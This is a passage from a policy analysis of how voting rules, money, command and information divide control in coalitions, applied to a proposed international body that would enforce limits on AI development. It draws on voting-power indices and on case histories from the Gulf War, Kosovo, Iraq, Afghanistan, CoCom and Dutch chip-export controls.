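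| Winning combination | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 80 | A, B |
| A, C | 55 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 85 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 85 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 60 | A, C |
| A, C, E | 60 | A, C |
| A, D, E | 55 | A, D, E |
| A, B, C, D | 95 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 95 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 90 | A |
| A, C, D, E | 65 | A |
| B, C, D, E | 55 | B, C, D, E |
| A, B, C, D, E | 100 | None |

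A is decisive 12 times, B and C 4 times each, and D and E twice each, for a total of 24. Each member's share of the voting power is its count divided by 24, so A has 50 per cent, B and C have 16.7 per cent each, and D and E have 8.3 per cent each.

B pays 3.5 times as much as C for equal power. Either can form a majority with A, and without A, each needs all the other remaining members. If B cut its contribution to 10 to match C, A would have 45 of the remaining 75 votes, a majority by itself, and B would lose its say along with every other member. B's extra money therefore keeps A from controlling the council alone, which also benefits C, D and E, although they don't pay for it.

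B would do better to ask for a higher threshold. If 66 votes are needed, A and the three small members together are one vote short, so every winning combination must include both A and B. A and B are decisive in all eight such combinations, so each has half the power. C, D and E have none, although together they pay a fifth of the budget.

At a threshold of 65, A could pass a proposal with the three small members and without B. The Banzhaf shares would be 47.4 per cent for A, 36.8 per cent for B and 5.3 per cent for each of the others, fairly close to what they pay. Rounding the threshold up from 65 to 66 would leave the three small members with no voting power, even if negotiators had spent months on the contributions.

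### Blocking and initiating

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another index in 1954. It counts the orders in which members might join in support of a proposal, rather than the combinations. The member who brings the total up to the threshold is pivotal. If D joins first, then A, then C, the total rises from 5 to 50 to 60, so C is pivotal at a threshold of 51. Five members can join in 120 different orders. A is pivotal in 60 of them, B and C in 20 each, and D and E in 10 each.

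The resulting shares happen to match the Banzhaf shares exactly. The two methods usually give somewhat different results because they weight the combinations differently. Banzhaf's method counts all combinations equally, while Shapley and Shubik's gives a decisive vote that follows s others, in a council of n members, a weight of s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s. For votes on Commission proposals in 1958, Belgium's Banzhaf share was 14.3 per cent and its Shapley-Shubik share was 15 per cent, while Luxembourg's share was zero under both methods.

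A single figure for a member's share of voting power does not distinguish its power to prevent action from its power to initiate it, a difference that matters a great deal for enforcement. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured the two separately. The power to prevent is the fraction of winning combinations that the member could defeat by leaving. The power to initiate is the fraction of losing combinations that it could turn into winning ones by joining. Coleman also measured the body's power to act, which is the fraction of all combinations that win.

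| | Threshold of 51 | Threshold of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Council's power to act | 14 of 32 (44%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| A: prevent / initiate | 86% / 67% | 100% / 33% |
| B: prevent / initiate | 29% / 22% | 100% / 33% |
| C: prevent / initiate | 29% / 22% | 0% / 0% |
| D and E, each: prevent / initiate | 14% / 11% | 0% / 0% |

A's Banzhaf share is 50 per cent at both thresholds, but at 66 A gains an absolute veto and loses half its power to initiate. A state would welcome that exchange if it mainly feared inspections of its own laboratories, but not if it mainly wanted to stop somebody else's project.

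Petróczy calculates that the United States has 23.26 per cent of the Banzhaf power in the IMF when decisions need half the votes, well above its share of the votes. When decisions need 85 per cent, its power apparently falls to 2.91 per cent, the same as Japan's, China's and Germany's, even though it is the only member with a veto.

This happens because the index treats every combination of the 191 members as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. Coin tosses hardly ever produce an 85 per cent majority, and when they do, it is only barely, so almost any large member could defeat the proposal by switching sides. Coleman's power to prevent has the same problem, since the same assumption would put Japan's score close to 100 per cent. Governments do not vote at random, however, and when nearly all of them favour a proposal, the United States can still block it but Japan cannot.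 An AI coalition with similar voting rules should check which members can block a decision alone before it consults any index.

Petróczy also found that power would best match voting weight at a threshold of 58 or 60 per cent, depending on the measure. At 58 per cent, American power would be 16.94 per cent, but the board would be less decisive, because only about 26 per cent of combinations would win, compared with about half at a simple majority. Changing the weights instead can have perverse effects. Petróczy cites Dreyer and Schotter's analysis of an earlier IMF reform that cut the voting weights of 38 countries but increased their power on the Banzhaf index.

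### Councils that decide by consensus

In a council such as the one in MIRI's draft, whose two members must agree, a proposal passes under only one of the four possible combinations of votes. Both members are decisive in that combination, so the method assigns each half the power. All the other parties to the treaty have none, since they have no vote.

If Britain joined, each member's share of voting power would fall to a third. Washington and Beijing could each still block any action, but the three governments would find it harder to start one. If n members each have a veto and vote yes or no at random, a proposal passes with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is one in four with two members, one in eight with three and one in 32 with five.

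Real governments would probably agree more often than that, partly because they would not bother to vote on hopeless proposals. If each approved nine proposals in ten, independently of the others, two members would pass 81 per cent of them, five would pass 59 per cent and fifteen only 21 per cent. The decline would be gentler if members tended to want the same things, and it would disappear if they always agreed. A coalition can therefore add like-minded members without slowing down much, but those members also do the least to check the others.

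The number of members matters less when none of them has a veto. A council of fifteen with equal votes and a simple majority, as in the rival draft treaty, would pass half of all proposals if members voted at random, twice as many as the council of two. On this measure, requiring consensus slows a council more than the extra members Scher and colleagues want to avoid, though the calculation leaves out the time fifteen delegations would need to negotiate.

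The UN Security Council combines a majority rule with five vetoes. It originally had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If an abstention counts as a no, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes pass a resolution, or 2.8 per cent. The present council has fifteen members and needs nine votes, with the same five vetoes, and 2.6 per cent of combinations pass. Coleman concluded that the original rules left the council almost unable to act and that enlargement reduced its power further. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, which makes action somewhat easier.

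A member with more than half the votes decides everything that needs a simple majority, and the others have no more say than Luxembourg did, however much they pay. In the early years of Intelsat, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone in this way.

### What the indices leave out

Many political scientists object that these calculations leave out most of politics. In the five-state council, some members would be more willing to vote together than others. If A and B were rivals who never supported the same proposal, only six of the fourteen winning combinations at a threshold of 51 could occur. C would be decisive in four of them and B in one. C would become a much sought-after partner, while B, which pays more than a third of the budget, could win only with the support of all three small members.

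Some researchers have tried to build preferences into the index. Petróczy describes work by Aleskerov and colleagues, who adjusted the calculation for regional and political ties among IMF members. At high thresholds, they found that the group of countries that the Netherlands represents had more power than the United States, even though the United States has a veto. This result depends on how the researchers turn ties into numbers. Ties also change, so an index of this kind calculated for an AI council in 2026 might be out of date after one election.

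Members can also agree to vote as a bloc. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* recalculates Luxembourg's power assuming that it, Belgium and the Netherlands first decided by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. If every state votes at random, Luxembourg settles the bloc's position half the time, when the other two disagree. The bloc settles the outcome 3/8 of the time, when exactly two of the three large states vote yes. Luxembourg is therefore decisive in 3/16 of cases, as often as Belgium or the Netherlands.

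A bloc can also help states outside it. If C, D and E in the invented council always voted together, any two of A, B and the bloc could reach 51 votes, and each would have a third of the power. C, D and E already had a third between them, so they would gain nothing, but B would gain power at A's expense.

Control of the agenda is another gap. The Commission chose what to propose, and the council could accept its text with 12 votes but needed all six members to change it. A well-judged proposal could therefore pass even if most governments preferred a different version. A technical body that drafted compute limits for an AI coalition would have similar influence if the coalition's governing council could approve a draft more easily than amend it.

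Governments can also act outside the meeting. In 1965 France boycotted the council. Under the settlement reached in Luxembourg the following year, when a member's vital interests were at stake, the others would keep negotiating until they found an acceptable compromise. This gave every member an informal veto without changing the voting weights. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks and proposed the compromise. The Congressional Research Service cites studies suggesting that the United States also has considerable influence at the IMF beyond its formal vote.

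Defenders reply that the indices are meant to measure only the rules. Coleman accepted that such an analysis cannot predict behaviour by itself, and offered it as one input to a prediction. Leaving out preferences can help people drafting a treaty, because the treaty may last for decades and nobody knows which governments will be friends by then. The rules should be fair whichever members are on good terms.

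The defence works better for some results than for others. Luxembourg's zero on Commission proposals holds however likely each combination of votes is, because its own vote could never change the total from losing to winning. The same is true of an American veto at an 85 per cent threshold. A figure such as 16.7 per cent, however, assumes that all combinations are equally likely, so it is not a forecast of how often B will get its way.

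### Having the right to decide, and knowing enough to use it

A member can also influence a decision because it knows more than those who vote on it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Their term "real authority" means much the same as real control.

Their model has two parties. The principal has the right to choose a project, and the agent can only recommend one. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each can put effort into finding out. If the principal succeeds, it picks the project it likes best. If only the agent succeeds, it recommends its own favourite, and the principal accepts if that is better than doing nothing. If both fail, no project goes ahead.

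If the principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent learns them with probability e, the agent makes the effective choice with probability (1 − E) × e.

In the five-state council with a threshold of 66, D has no voting power (its Banzhaf index is zero). But suppose D owns the best satellites, and the council has to choose which suspected data centre to inspect. The council's own staff can identify a suitable site 20 per cent of the time, and D can do so 80 per cent of the time. If the council turns to D only when its own staff find no site, it follows D's recommendation in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8), and in 16 per cent nobody finds a site. D therefore picks the target more than three times as often as the council does itself.

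D has limited influence because the council will accept D's recommendation only if it is better than doing nothing. For example, inspecting the most dangerous site might be worth 10 to the council, while D would rather send inspectors to a commercial rival's site, which is worth 6. The council would accept, because 6 is better than nothing. If inspecting the rival would cause a diplomatic row and leave the council worse off than doing nothing, it would refuse, and D would have to suggest another site.

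The council could reduce its dependence on D by investing in its own analysts. If they could identify a site 60 per cent of the time, D's share of the choices would fall to 32 per cent, provided that D kept looking as hard as before. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that D would look less hard, because an agent has less reason to gather information when the principal is more likely to overrule it. If D's chance of success fell to 50 per cent, it would choose only 20 per cent of the targets. The council would have more control over inspections, but it would miss more violations because the share of cases in which nobody found a site would rise from 16 to 20 per cent.

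Aghion and Tirole had firms in mind, and states differ from employees in relevant ways. D might invent or exaggerate evidence, which the model does not allow for. D might also share its images with one voting member before the others, or disable the site without waiting for a decision. But the council could ask a second country with satellites to check D's information, making it harder for D to steer the inspectors.

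MIRI's draft largely avoids giving votes to governments that lack the information to use them well, because the two governments with all the votes also receive all the data. A council of fifteen equal members would be more likely to have this problem. Each would have 6.7 per cent of the voting power, but if only two had good satellites and spies, the other thirteen would often be choosing from a list of sites those two had drawn up.

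## Case histories of military coalitions: money, command and vetoes

Members of military coalitions bargain over who pays, who commands and who may refuse, and seldom put an operation to a vote. Payment, membership and control did not always go together in the Gulf, Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. Those wars are therefore useful for studying how the three can separate, but a poor guide to how often they do. The United States also led all four coalitions, so they are weak evidence about a coalition with two rival leaders, such as the one MIRI proposes.

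### The Gulf War: large payments and a Saudi veto

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States assembled a coalition to defend Saudi Arabia and then to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Thirty-six countries sent forces or support units, according to *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Conahan, 1991), testimony on behalf of the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress.

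Other governments paid for most of the American operation. The Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) estimates the incremental cost, meaning US spending that would not have happened without the war, at $61 billion. Allies pledged almost $54 billion of that, or nearly 90 per cent. Conahan reached a total above $100 billion by adding about $50 billion for maintaining the forces involved and up to $10 billion for related costs, such as writing off Egypt's $7 billion debt. On that basis the allies paid about half. But Congress needed only $47.5 billion of new money for 1991 and 1992, and allied cash could cover all of it. Each figure is defensible, and governments arguing over fair shares in an AI coalition would have a similar choice of how to measure costs.

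| Member | Pledged to the United States | Military part | Influence on the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $16.8 billion | Bases, its own forces and command of the Arab contingents | Could refuse an attack from its territory |
| Kuwait | $16.1 billion | The remains of its army, which Americans retrained | Little; it needed the others to recover its country |
| Japan | $10.0 billion | No combat forces | Sent part of its money to other members |
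| Germany | $6.6 billion | Aircraft in Turkey and ships in the Mediterranean | Little over the timing or conduct of the war |
| Egypt | None | 40,000 troops | Obtained a promise of American armoured support |
| Syria | None | 15,000 troops | Declined to attack, then took a role in the rear |
| Britain | None | An armoured division and other forces | Had its division moved to the main attack |

The allies paid Washington more reliably than they compensated countries hurt by the embargo on Iraq. By the end of July 1991, the United States had received about 85 per cent of what they had promised it. Turkey, Jordan, Egypt and other affected countries had received $8.9 billion of a promised $16.1 billion, or 55 per cent, by May. The comparison is inexact because the dates differ slightly and aid projects take time, but a trading partner considering an embargo on AI chips would still have reason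 to ask for its compensation in advance.

Japan and Germany both hesitated before helping to pay for the Gulf War. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions*, reports that Japan first pledged $1 billion, then doubled the amount after sharp criticism, and that a German official argued a mainly American deployment "should be paid for by one nation". *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (Bennett, Lepgold and Unger, 1994) tested whether the size of a state's economy explains its contribution better than the threat it perceives, its dependence on allies or its domestic institutions. It found that dependence on American protection best explained why Japan and Germany paid, and that domestic constraints explained why they sent money instead of combat troops.

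A government that pays to keep its protector friendly gains little control, because it cannot easily threaten to stop paying. Japan did keep some control over the money itself. American officials believed that its $9 billion pledge for 1991 was entirely for the United States, while Tokyo said that it was for the multinational force. Conahan knew of no formal written agreement that settled the matter. Japan gave $700 million to other countries, and President George H. W. Bush eventually accepted Tokyo's position.

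Governments rarely give up full command of their forces. They usually lend a foreign commander narrower, revocable powers, such as the power to assign missions. The Gulf War coalition had two parallel chains of command. General Norman Schwarzkopf led the Americans and, for most purposes, the British and French, while the Saudi prince Khalid ibn Sultan led the Arab and Islamic contingents. American and Saudi officers staffed a coordination centre in Riyadh, but it had no command authority.

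The Arab forces followed the American lead in practice without formally ceding authority, according to the US Army history *The Offensive Takes Shape*. American special forces also created 109 teams to train and work with other coalition members' troops. Arab units reported to the Saudis, which could take time, but the American teams reported up their own chain of command. The Department of Defense says this gave Schwarzkopf a faster way to learn where the Arab units were and what condition they were in.

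The United States began the move towards war on 30 October 1990, when Bush decided to double the American force in Saudi Arabia to more than 400,000. The New York Review of Books describes the decision as apparently made narrowly in the White House. Six days later Secretary of State James Baker met King Fahd. They agreed that American forces would be under American control in any invasion of Iraq, but that an invasion would need the approval of both Bush and the king, according to a chronology released by the Department of Defense (1996). The Friday Times' *Gulf War Log* reports that Baker later returned to ask for permission, which the king gave on condition that he was warned beforehand.

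Saudi Arabia had this veto because the Americans needed its territory. Kuwait pledged almost as much money but had no comparable power. On the day Baker met the king, Kuwait's exiled emir told reporters he wanted his country liberated "today--before tomorrow" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. and Saudis Agree on Who Will Command GIs*, 1990). The air war began more than two months later, and the ground attack five weeks after that. American officials chose the date of the ground attack nearly two weeks ahead (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Officials Set Date for the Attack Nearly 2 Weeks Ago*). Bush telephoned the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, a few hours before the attack began.

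The United States also decided when the war would end. On 27 February 1991 General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, telephoned Schwarzkopf to ask whether they could stop that evening. Powell recalls in *My American Journey* that Bush made the final decision at 5.57 pm. Bush then announced that all American and coalition forces would suspend offensive operations at midnight. Schwarzkopf later said he had recommended carrying on. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney disputed this, but both described the decision as the president's (*Cheney and Bush Dispute Schwarzkopf on War's End*, Los Angeles Times).

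Bush said in the announcement that he had consulted coalition partners (Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). HuffPost's *Desert Storm Turns Twenty* places the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, at the decisive White House meeting that afternoon. Hurd had also said that Britain did not want to fight longer than necessary. Since the main partners apparently wanted to stop too, this episode is not evidence of whether one of them could have prolonged the war. King Fahd never used his veto, so nobody knows whether the United States would have respected it.

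Members with troops could at least decline to use them. Syria refused at the end of December to join the offensive. It changed its mind on the eve of the ground war, and American planners gave it rear duties. Military officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S., British Troops Given Attacking Role*) that earlier doubts about whether Arab forces would attack, and those forces' military weaknesses, had helped to put American and British troops in the lead. Arab governments thus influenced the plan, but mainly by making the Americans rely on them less.

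### Kosovo: nineteen governments and a list of targets

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. The smaller allies had much more influence over this campaign than Japan or Germany had over the Gulf War, although the United States again supplied most of the forces. It provided 700 of the 1,055 aircraft, more than 90 per cent of the refuelling planes and all the tactical jamming of enemy radar and communications, according to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*. The Americans flew over 60 per cent of the sorties, compared with about a fifth in Libya in 2011.

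The Kosovo air campaign was formally a NATO operation that needed the consent of all nineteen members. An American task force, Noble Anvil, operated alongside the alliance's command. It controlled the American forces and was responsible for all NATO targeting, according to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001). The United States also scheduled and controlled its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and its cruise missiles separately. The allies could therefore object to a target, but they had no authority over the most sensitive weapons used against it.

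NATO approved only about fifty targets before its campaign against Yugoslavia and expected to hit them in two days. When Yugoslavia did not give in, commanders needed many more. A proposed target might go to American political leaders, NATO's council and individual allied governments, which wanted to limit civilian casualties and avoid a public backlash. Their reviews often added two weeks. Of the 778 fixed targets that the commanding general approved, 495 also needed higher-level approval, and more than 150 targets were still waiting when the war ended.

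Such a review could limit what a day's bombing achieved without stopping the war. Planners who wanted to stop production at one oil refinery identified several points to hit but received approval for only some of them, so the attack did not disable the refinery completely. In other cases, leaders withdrew approval so late that aircraft turned back on the way to their targets.

The GAO interviewed more than fifty senior and mid-level American officers about these restrictions. Many thought the restrictions had lengthened the campaign, caused more damage to Yugoslavia and exposed pilots to greater risk. Some senior officials estimated that the 78-day war took two to three times longer than it otherwise would have. They argued that the gradual escalation gave Yugoslav forces time to adapt and may have led President Slobodan Milosevic to underestimate the alliance. Officers in charge of finding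 Yugoslav air defences complained that radars that appeared briefly could be gone before the air operations centre gave permission to attack, according to *Friction and Operational Problems*.

Supporters of the arrangement can reply that the faster war may never have been possible. Some of the same American officials doubted that the campaign would have begun if certain allies had expected it to last almost three months. One ally had historic and religious ties to the Serbs. In another, part of the governing coalition threatened to leave the government if NATO used ground troops, so a dispute inside one cabinet could have deprived the alliance of a member's support. The GAO suggests that the allies stayed united "perhaps because of" the departures from American doctrine that its interviewees disliked. The preface to Lamb's *Operation Allied Force* also lists the alliance's survival among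 the campaign's most notable achievements.

That reply is persuasive about the first few days, when several governments might have refused to take part, but weaker as a defence of reviewing parts of a single refinery separately. Allies could have agreed on general limits and let the commander choose targets within them. NATO eventually moved in that direction, and the commanding general received authority to approve strikes on mobile targets and on fixed targets where fewer than twenty civilian casualties were likely.

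It is hard to tell from this evidence how much control the allies had. The 495 targets include those sent to American leaders for review, so the figure does not show how much delay the allies caused. The estimates of a shorter war cannot be tested, and they came from officers who had wanted to fight it differently. Most importantly, Washington allowed the allied reviews because it wanted to act through NATO. The allies had real influence while that remained true, but they could not have continued the same campaign without the Americans.

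### Iraq in 2003: a long list and a short invasion force

Four years later the United States chose a looser coalition. In late March 2003 the White House listed 49 countries, including the United States, as publicly committed to the war in Iraq. The list included Iceland, Costa Rica and Palau, which had no armies, and Turkey, whose parliament had refused to let American troops through. Some governments on the list had economic reasons to support Washington, and Henke cites several studies of American aid to members.

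Only four countries sent troops to invade Iraq in 2003. The United States supplied most of them, Britain about 46,000, Australia about 2,000 and Poland about 200. Denmark sent two naval vessels. More countries joined for the occupation, and at the end of 2003 roughly 24,000 troops from other countries were serving alongside some 120,000 Americans. By the spring of 2007 the number from other countries had fallen by about half, while the number of Americans had grown to around 145,000. By August 2009 only American troops remained.

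General Tommy Franks, an American, held formal command. British and Australian forces worked within his plan, but their governments kept national command, including the right to refuse particular missions. Eight days before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said publicly that there were "workarounds" if Britain could not take part. Britain was by far the largest partner, but its withdrawal would apparently have only delayed or complicated the war. Turkey's earlier refusal to let American troops invade from its territory did not prevent the war, since they invaded from the south.

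President George W. Bush gave the first order to attack after more than three hours of discussion with advisers in the Oval Office. New intelligence had arrived on the location of Iraqi leaders, possibly including Saddam Hussein. Stealth bombers were already in the air, and Bush had three minutes left to send them on or turn them back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Hands-Off President Jumps In*. No procedure for consulting 48 other governments could have worked in that time.

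This scene is good evidence of who controlled the start of the war, but poor evidence of how the policy developed. Britain had pressed Washington to seek another UN resolution, and the Americans tried to get one before giving up. An ally may influence months of diplomacy without having any part in the last three minutes. The list of supporters may also have helped persuade voters or other governments, but that is separate from command.

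### Afghanistan: caveats and red cards

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan had far more active members. At its largest, in 2011, it had about 130,000 troops from nearly fifty countries, and roughly 90,000 of them were American. Every contingent answered to both the NATO commander in Kabul and its own government. From 2008 the NATO commander also commanded American forces in the country, and some American counter-terrorism units stayed outside the NATO chain of command.

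Many governments attached national caveats, which are restrictions on how a coalition commander may use their troops. Some barred their soldiers from offensive operations or from fighting at night. Others kept them in one region, as Germany largely did in the north. Each contingent also had a senior officer, the "red card" holder, who could refuse an order on the government's behalf. The NATO commander therefore could not compel German infantry to fight in the south.

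In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), a study based largely on interviews with officers and officials, David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman explain the differences between contingents. They treat each government as a principal that sends an agent abroad and worries about what the agent will do. The government can choose a cautious officer, write narrow instructions, require phone calls home, or reward and punish the officer afterwards. A caveat is one of these tools, and a government that removes its written caveats may keep control through the others.

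Auerswald and Saideman found that governments made up of several parties usually imposed tighter restrictions on their troops than those led by a president or a single party. The parties had to agree on a mission, and they often accepted narrow rules to get the most reluctant partner's consent. Individual leaders also mattered. France loosened its restrictions after Nicolas Sarkozy replaced Jacques Chirac as president, although its institutions and its place in the alliance had not changed. A commander who compared only French troop numbers in 2006 and 2009 could have missed the more important change in what those troops were allowed to do.

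Caveats let a member withhold its own forces but not set the strategy. In December 2009 President Barack Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more American troops to Afghanistan and begin bringing them home in July 2011. Allies then promised about 7,000 more. In February 2010 the Dutch government collapsed in a dispute over keeping its soldiers in Uruzgan province, and the soldiers left that summer. Other troops, mainly American and Australian, took over, and the campaign continued.

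The end of the mission is even stronger evidence, because Americans were by then a minority of the troops. In early 2021 the successor NATO mission had about 9,600 troops, of whom about 2,500 were American. In April President Joe Biden decided to withdraw the American troops, and the other members left too. They depended on American aircraft, transport and medical evacuation, which none of them could replace quickly enough to keep the mission going. In August European leaders asked Biden to extend the Kabul evacuation beyond 31 August, and he declined.

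A contingent's government could still have a great deal of power locally. Lead countries in particular provinces decided how their soldiers patrolled and which projects they funded, so even small contributors could have some control. The evidence on caveats is incomplete because governments kept many of them secret. An outsider might see that a unit had stayed in its base without knowing whether its government, its commander or a shortage of helicopters had kept it there.

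### Disabling a data centre

An operation against an AI project could be much shorter than any of these wars. Suppose a coalition of thirty states learns that a country outside it is carrying out a prohibited training run. One member has software that can exploit a flaw to shut down the data centre's cooling system, but the operator is likely to fix the flaw within a day.

The member with the software would have the same kind of advantage as the Americans had with refuelling planes and jammers, but a stronger reason for secrecy. Allies could know that a B-2 existed without making it useless, but if one of the thirty governments leaked the flaw that the software exploits, the target's operator could fix it in an hour. The owner would probably describe the target to its partners and keep the method to itself, as the Americans did with some of their aircraft over Kosovo. Allies reviewed targets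 in 1999 mainly to judge the risk to civilians. The partners would struggle to do that without knowing the method, for example if a hospital depended on the same building.

They would also have very little time. A review that took two weeks, as many did in Kosovo, would be useless against a flaw that lasted a day. Even the faster procedure in MIRI's draft gives a suspected country five days to explain itself. The draft's emergency exception would let the attacker skip that wait, but the attacker would also be the one claiming an emergency.

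Command posts would matter less in a single cyber operation than in a long war. Noble Anvil's staff worked on targets for weeks, and thousands of small choices added up to a strategy. A cyber operation involves few such choices, and the state that wrote the software would make nearly all of them. Command matters more in an inspectorate, whose director decides every week where to send scarce experts. A middle-sized member that wanted lasting influence might do better to seek the directorship than a place in a joint military headquarters.

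Intelligence could be decisive in both settings. Late information about Iraqi leaders changed how the 2003 war began, and the people who had it also chose whether to act. In the AI case, the owner of the software might report that the training run was hours from finishing, and most of the other 29 governments could not check this before the deadline.

The more a coalition needs a member's help, the more that member's refusal matters. King Fahd's consent mattered because there was no good substitute for Saudi bases. Turkey's refusal made the invasion harder but did not stop it, and Syria's refusal had little effect. A cyberattack might need no foreign base, so members near the target would lose the leverage that geography gave the Saudis. They would regain it if the attack failed and the coalition turned to bombers that needed access to their runways and airspace. A powerful member can escape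 a partner's veto by choosing a method that does not require the partner's help.

In June 2025, during Israel's air campaign against Iran, European leaders at a summit of the Group of 7, an informal group of rich democracies, tried to find out whether President Trump would attack Fordow, an underground nuclear facility. According to KION, Trump did not tell them. Days later, American aircraft struck it with heavy bombs that Israel did not have. Israel had been able to start the campaign, but it needed the United States to strike Fordow. The Europeans had no formal say in the decision, so the episode is evidence about capabilities, not about how a treaty would work.

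A red card would be of little use to most members in such an operation. Belgium could forbid its own specialists to help, but the attacker would not need them. Belgium's leverage would come from any help the attacker wanted afterwards. The target might rebuild its data centre, and stopping it could take years of sanctions, customs checks and refused chip sales. A government that expected to need this help would have a reason to listen to its allies before acting, much as Washington accepted NATO's reviews to keep the alliance behind the war. It would have much less reason to listen if it thought one attack would be enough.

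The allies could make better use of that leverage by agreeing on limits in advance. The Kosovo rule on strikes likely to cause fewer than twenty civilian casualties is a possible model. An AI coalition could agree that a member may disable an isolated data centre without further approval but must consult the others if the building also serves hospitals or power grids. This would allow action within hours and give other governments a say over the most dangerous cases. Those governments would still depend on the attacker's estimate of the harm, because nobody else would know exactly what its software could do.

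## Case histories of technology controls and inspections

An AI enforcement coalition would probably spend much more time licensing exports and inspecting buildings than disabling data centres. Governments have done both for decades, so we can compare what each coalition member contributed with what it controlled. In most of these cases, the coalition restricted an outsider, such as the Soviet Union or Iraq, which is easier than restricting its own leading members.

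### CoCom: a veto for everyone, used mostly by one

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in 1950 with seven members and grew to seventeen before it closed in 1994. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its founders may never have written down its terms, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress.

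The main cost was lost sales, which fell on each country's exporters. In the early years the United States could use aid to make allies accept this cost. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion. A US law provided for ending aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but Washington never ended any country's aid under it. When an ally wanted to make such a sale, American officials could agree to an exception in CoCom and use it to justify continuing the aid.

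CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could keep a new product off the embargo list. Once a product was listed, a firm needed every member's agreement to sell it, so any member could also block the sale.

The United States was usually the member that blocked requests for exceptions in CoCom. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Between 1974 and 1977 CoCom rejected 101 requests. By one study's count none of these were American, although American firms had made about 42 per cent of all requests. Washington screened its own exporters first, so weak American requests may never have reached CoCom. Even so, the record shows that one member can use a shared veto far more than the others.

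Delay was another form of control. Members were supposed to answer a request within 18 days, but the United States missed this deadline more often than any other member, and exporters could lose contracts while they waited. Some allied officials suspected that the United States was holding up their firms to help its own, while others blamed its slow bureaucracy.

The allies could get around CoCom's veto. A government could declare a national interest and proceed with a sale that CoCom had rejected, which happened about twelve times in thirty years. More often, it kept an awkward case off the agenda and dealt with other governments directly. A French official told the study's researchers that when a country's real interests were at stake, "CoCom doesn't matter". Officials in several capitals still found CoCom useful, and West German officials thought that making it a formal organisation would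 probably destroy it.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, assess today's controls on China using the record of CoCom, which Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* covers at book length. They write that exceptions multiplied during the détente of the 1970s, partly because the United States requested so many itself. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to allow none, according to the National Academies. But enforcement still depended on each government. In one example of the haven problem, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm that had refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

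European allies resisted US controls most openly in 1982. After Poland declared martial law, the Reagan administration tried to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe and extended its sanctions to Western European companies. European governments told their firms to fulfil their contracts anyway, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. The United States could veto exceptions to export controls in CoCom, the allies' coordinating committee in Paris, but it could not make European governments enforce a rule they had not accepted.

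### ASML and the American rule

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. It had no equivalent of CoCom, the Cold War export-control body, so it negotiated with each supplier country separately. The Netherlands mattered most because it is home to ASML, which makes chip-making equipment. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress", with an implicit threat that the United States would use its power over foreign goods.

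The US power to control foreign chip-making machines comes mainly from the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a US regulation covering goods made abroad with American technology. Because almost every advanced chip-making machine relies on some American component or software, the rule lets Washington claim control over machines that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands and sells to China.

The Dutch had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. In 2023 they also restricted the best of the older type, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The United States then restricted two more DUV models on its own authority, arguing that they contained American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from both countries. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over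 the licensing of these models, using the American wording in the relevant parts of its own rules, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reported. The trade minister said the decision was for Dutch security, and it may have been, but the government regained formal authority to license the machines by adopting the restriction Washington had already imposed.

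Japan also tightened its controls, though it avoided naming China and resisted American pressure to include chemicals. South Korea passed no export control law for this purpose. The United States gave waivers to the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix and to Taiwan's TSMC so they could keep supplying their factories in China.

ASML kept its Chinese business under the early controls. China's share of its equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, as customers bought the machines they were still allowed to buy, then fell to 19 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*). Negotiating with one ally at a time had encouraged this rush, because Washington announced its rules before its partners did, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile.

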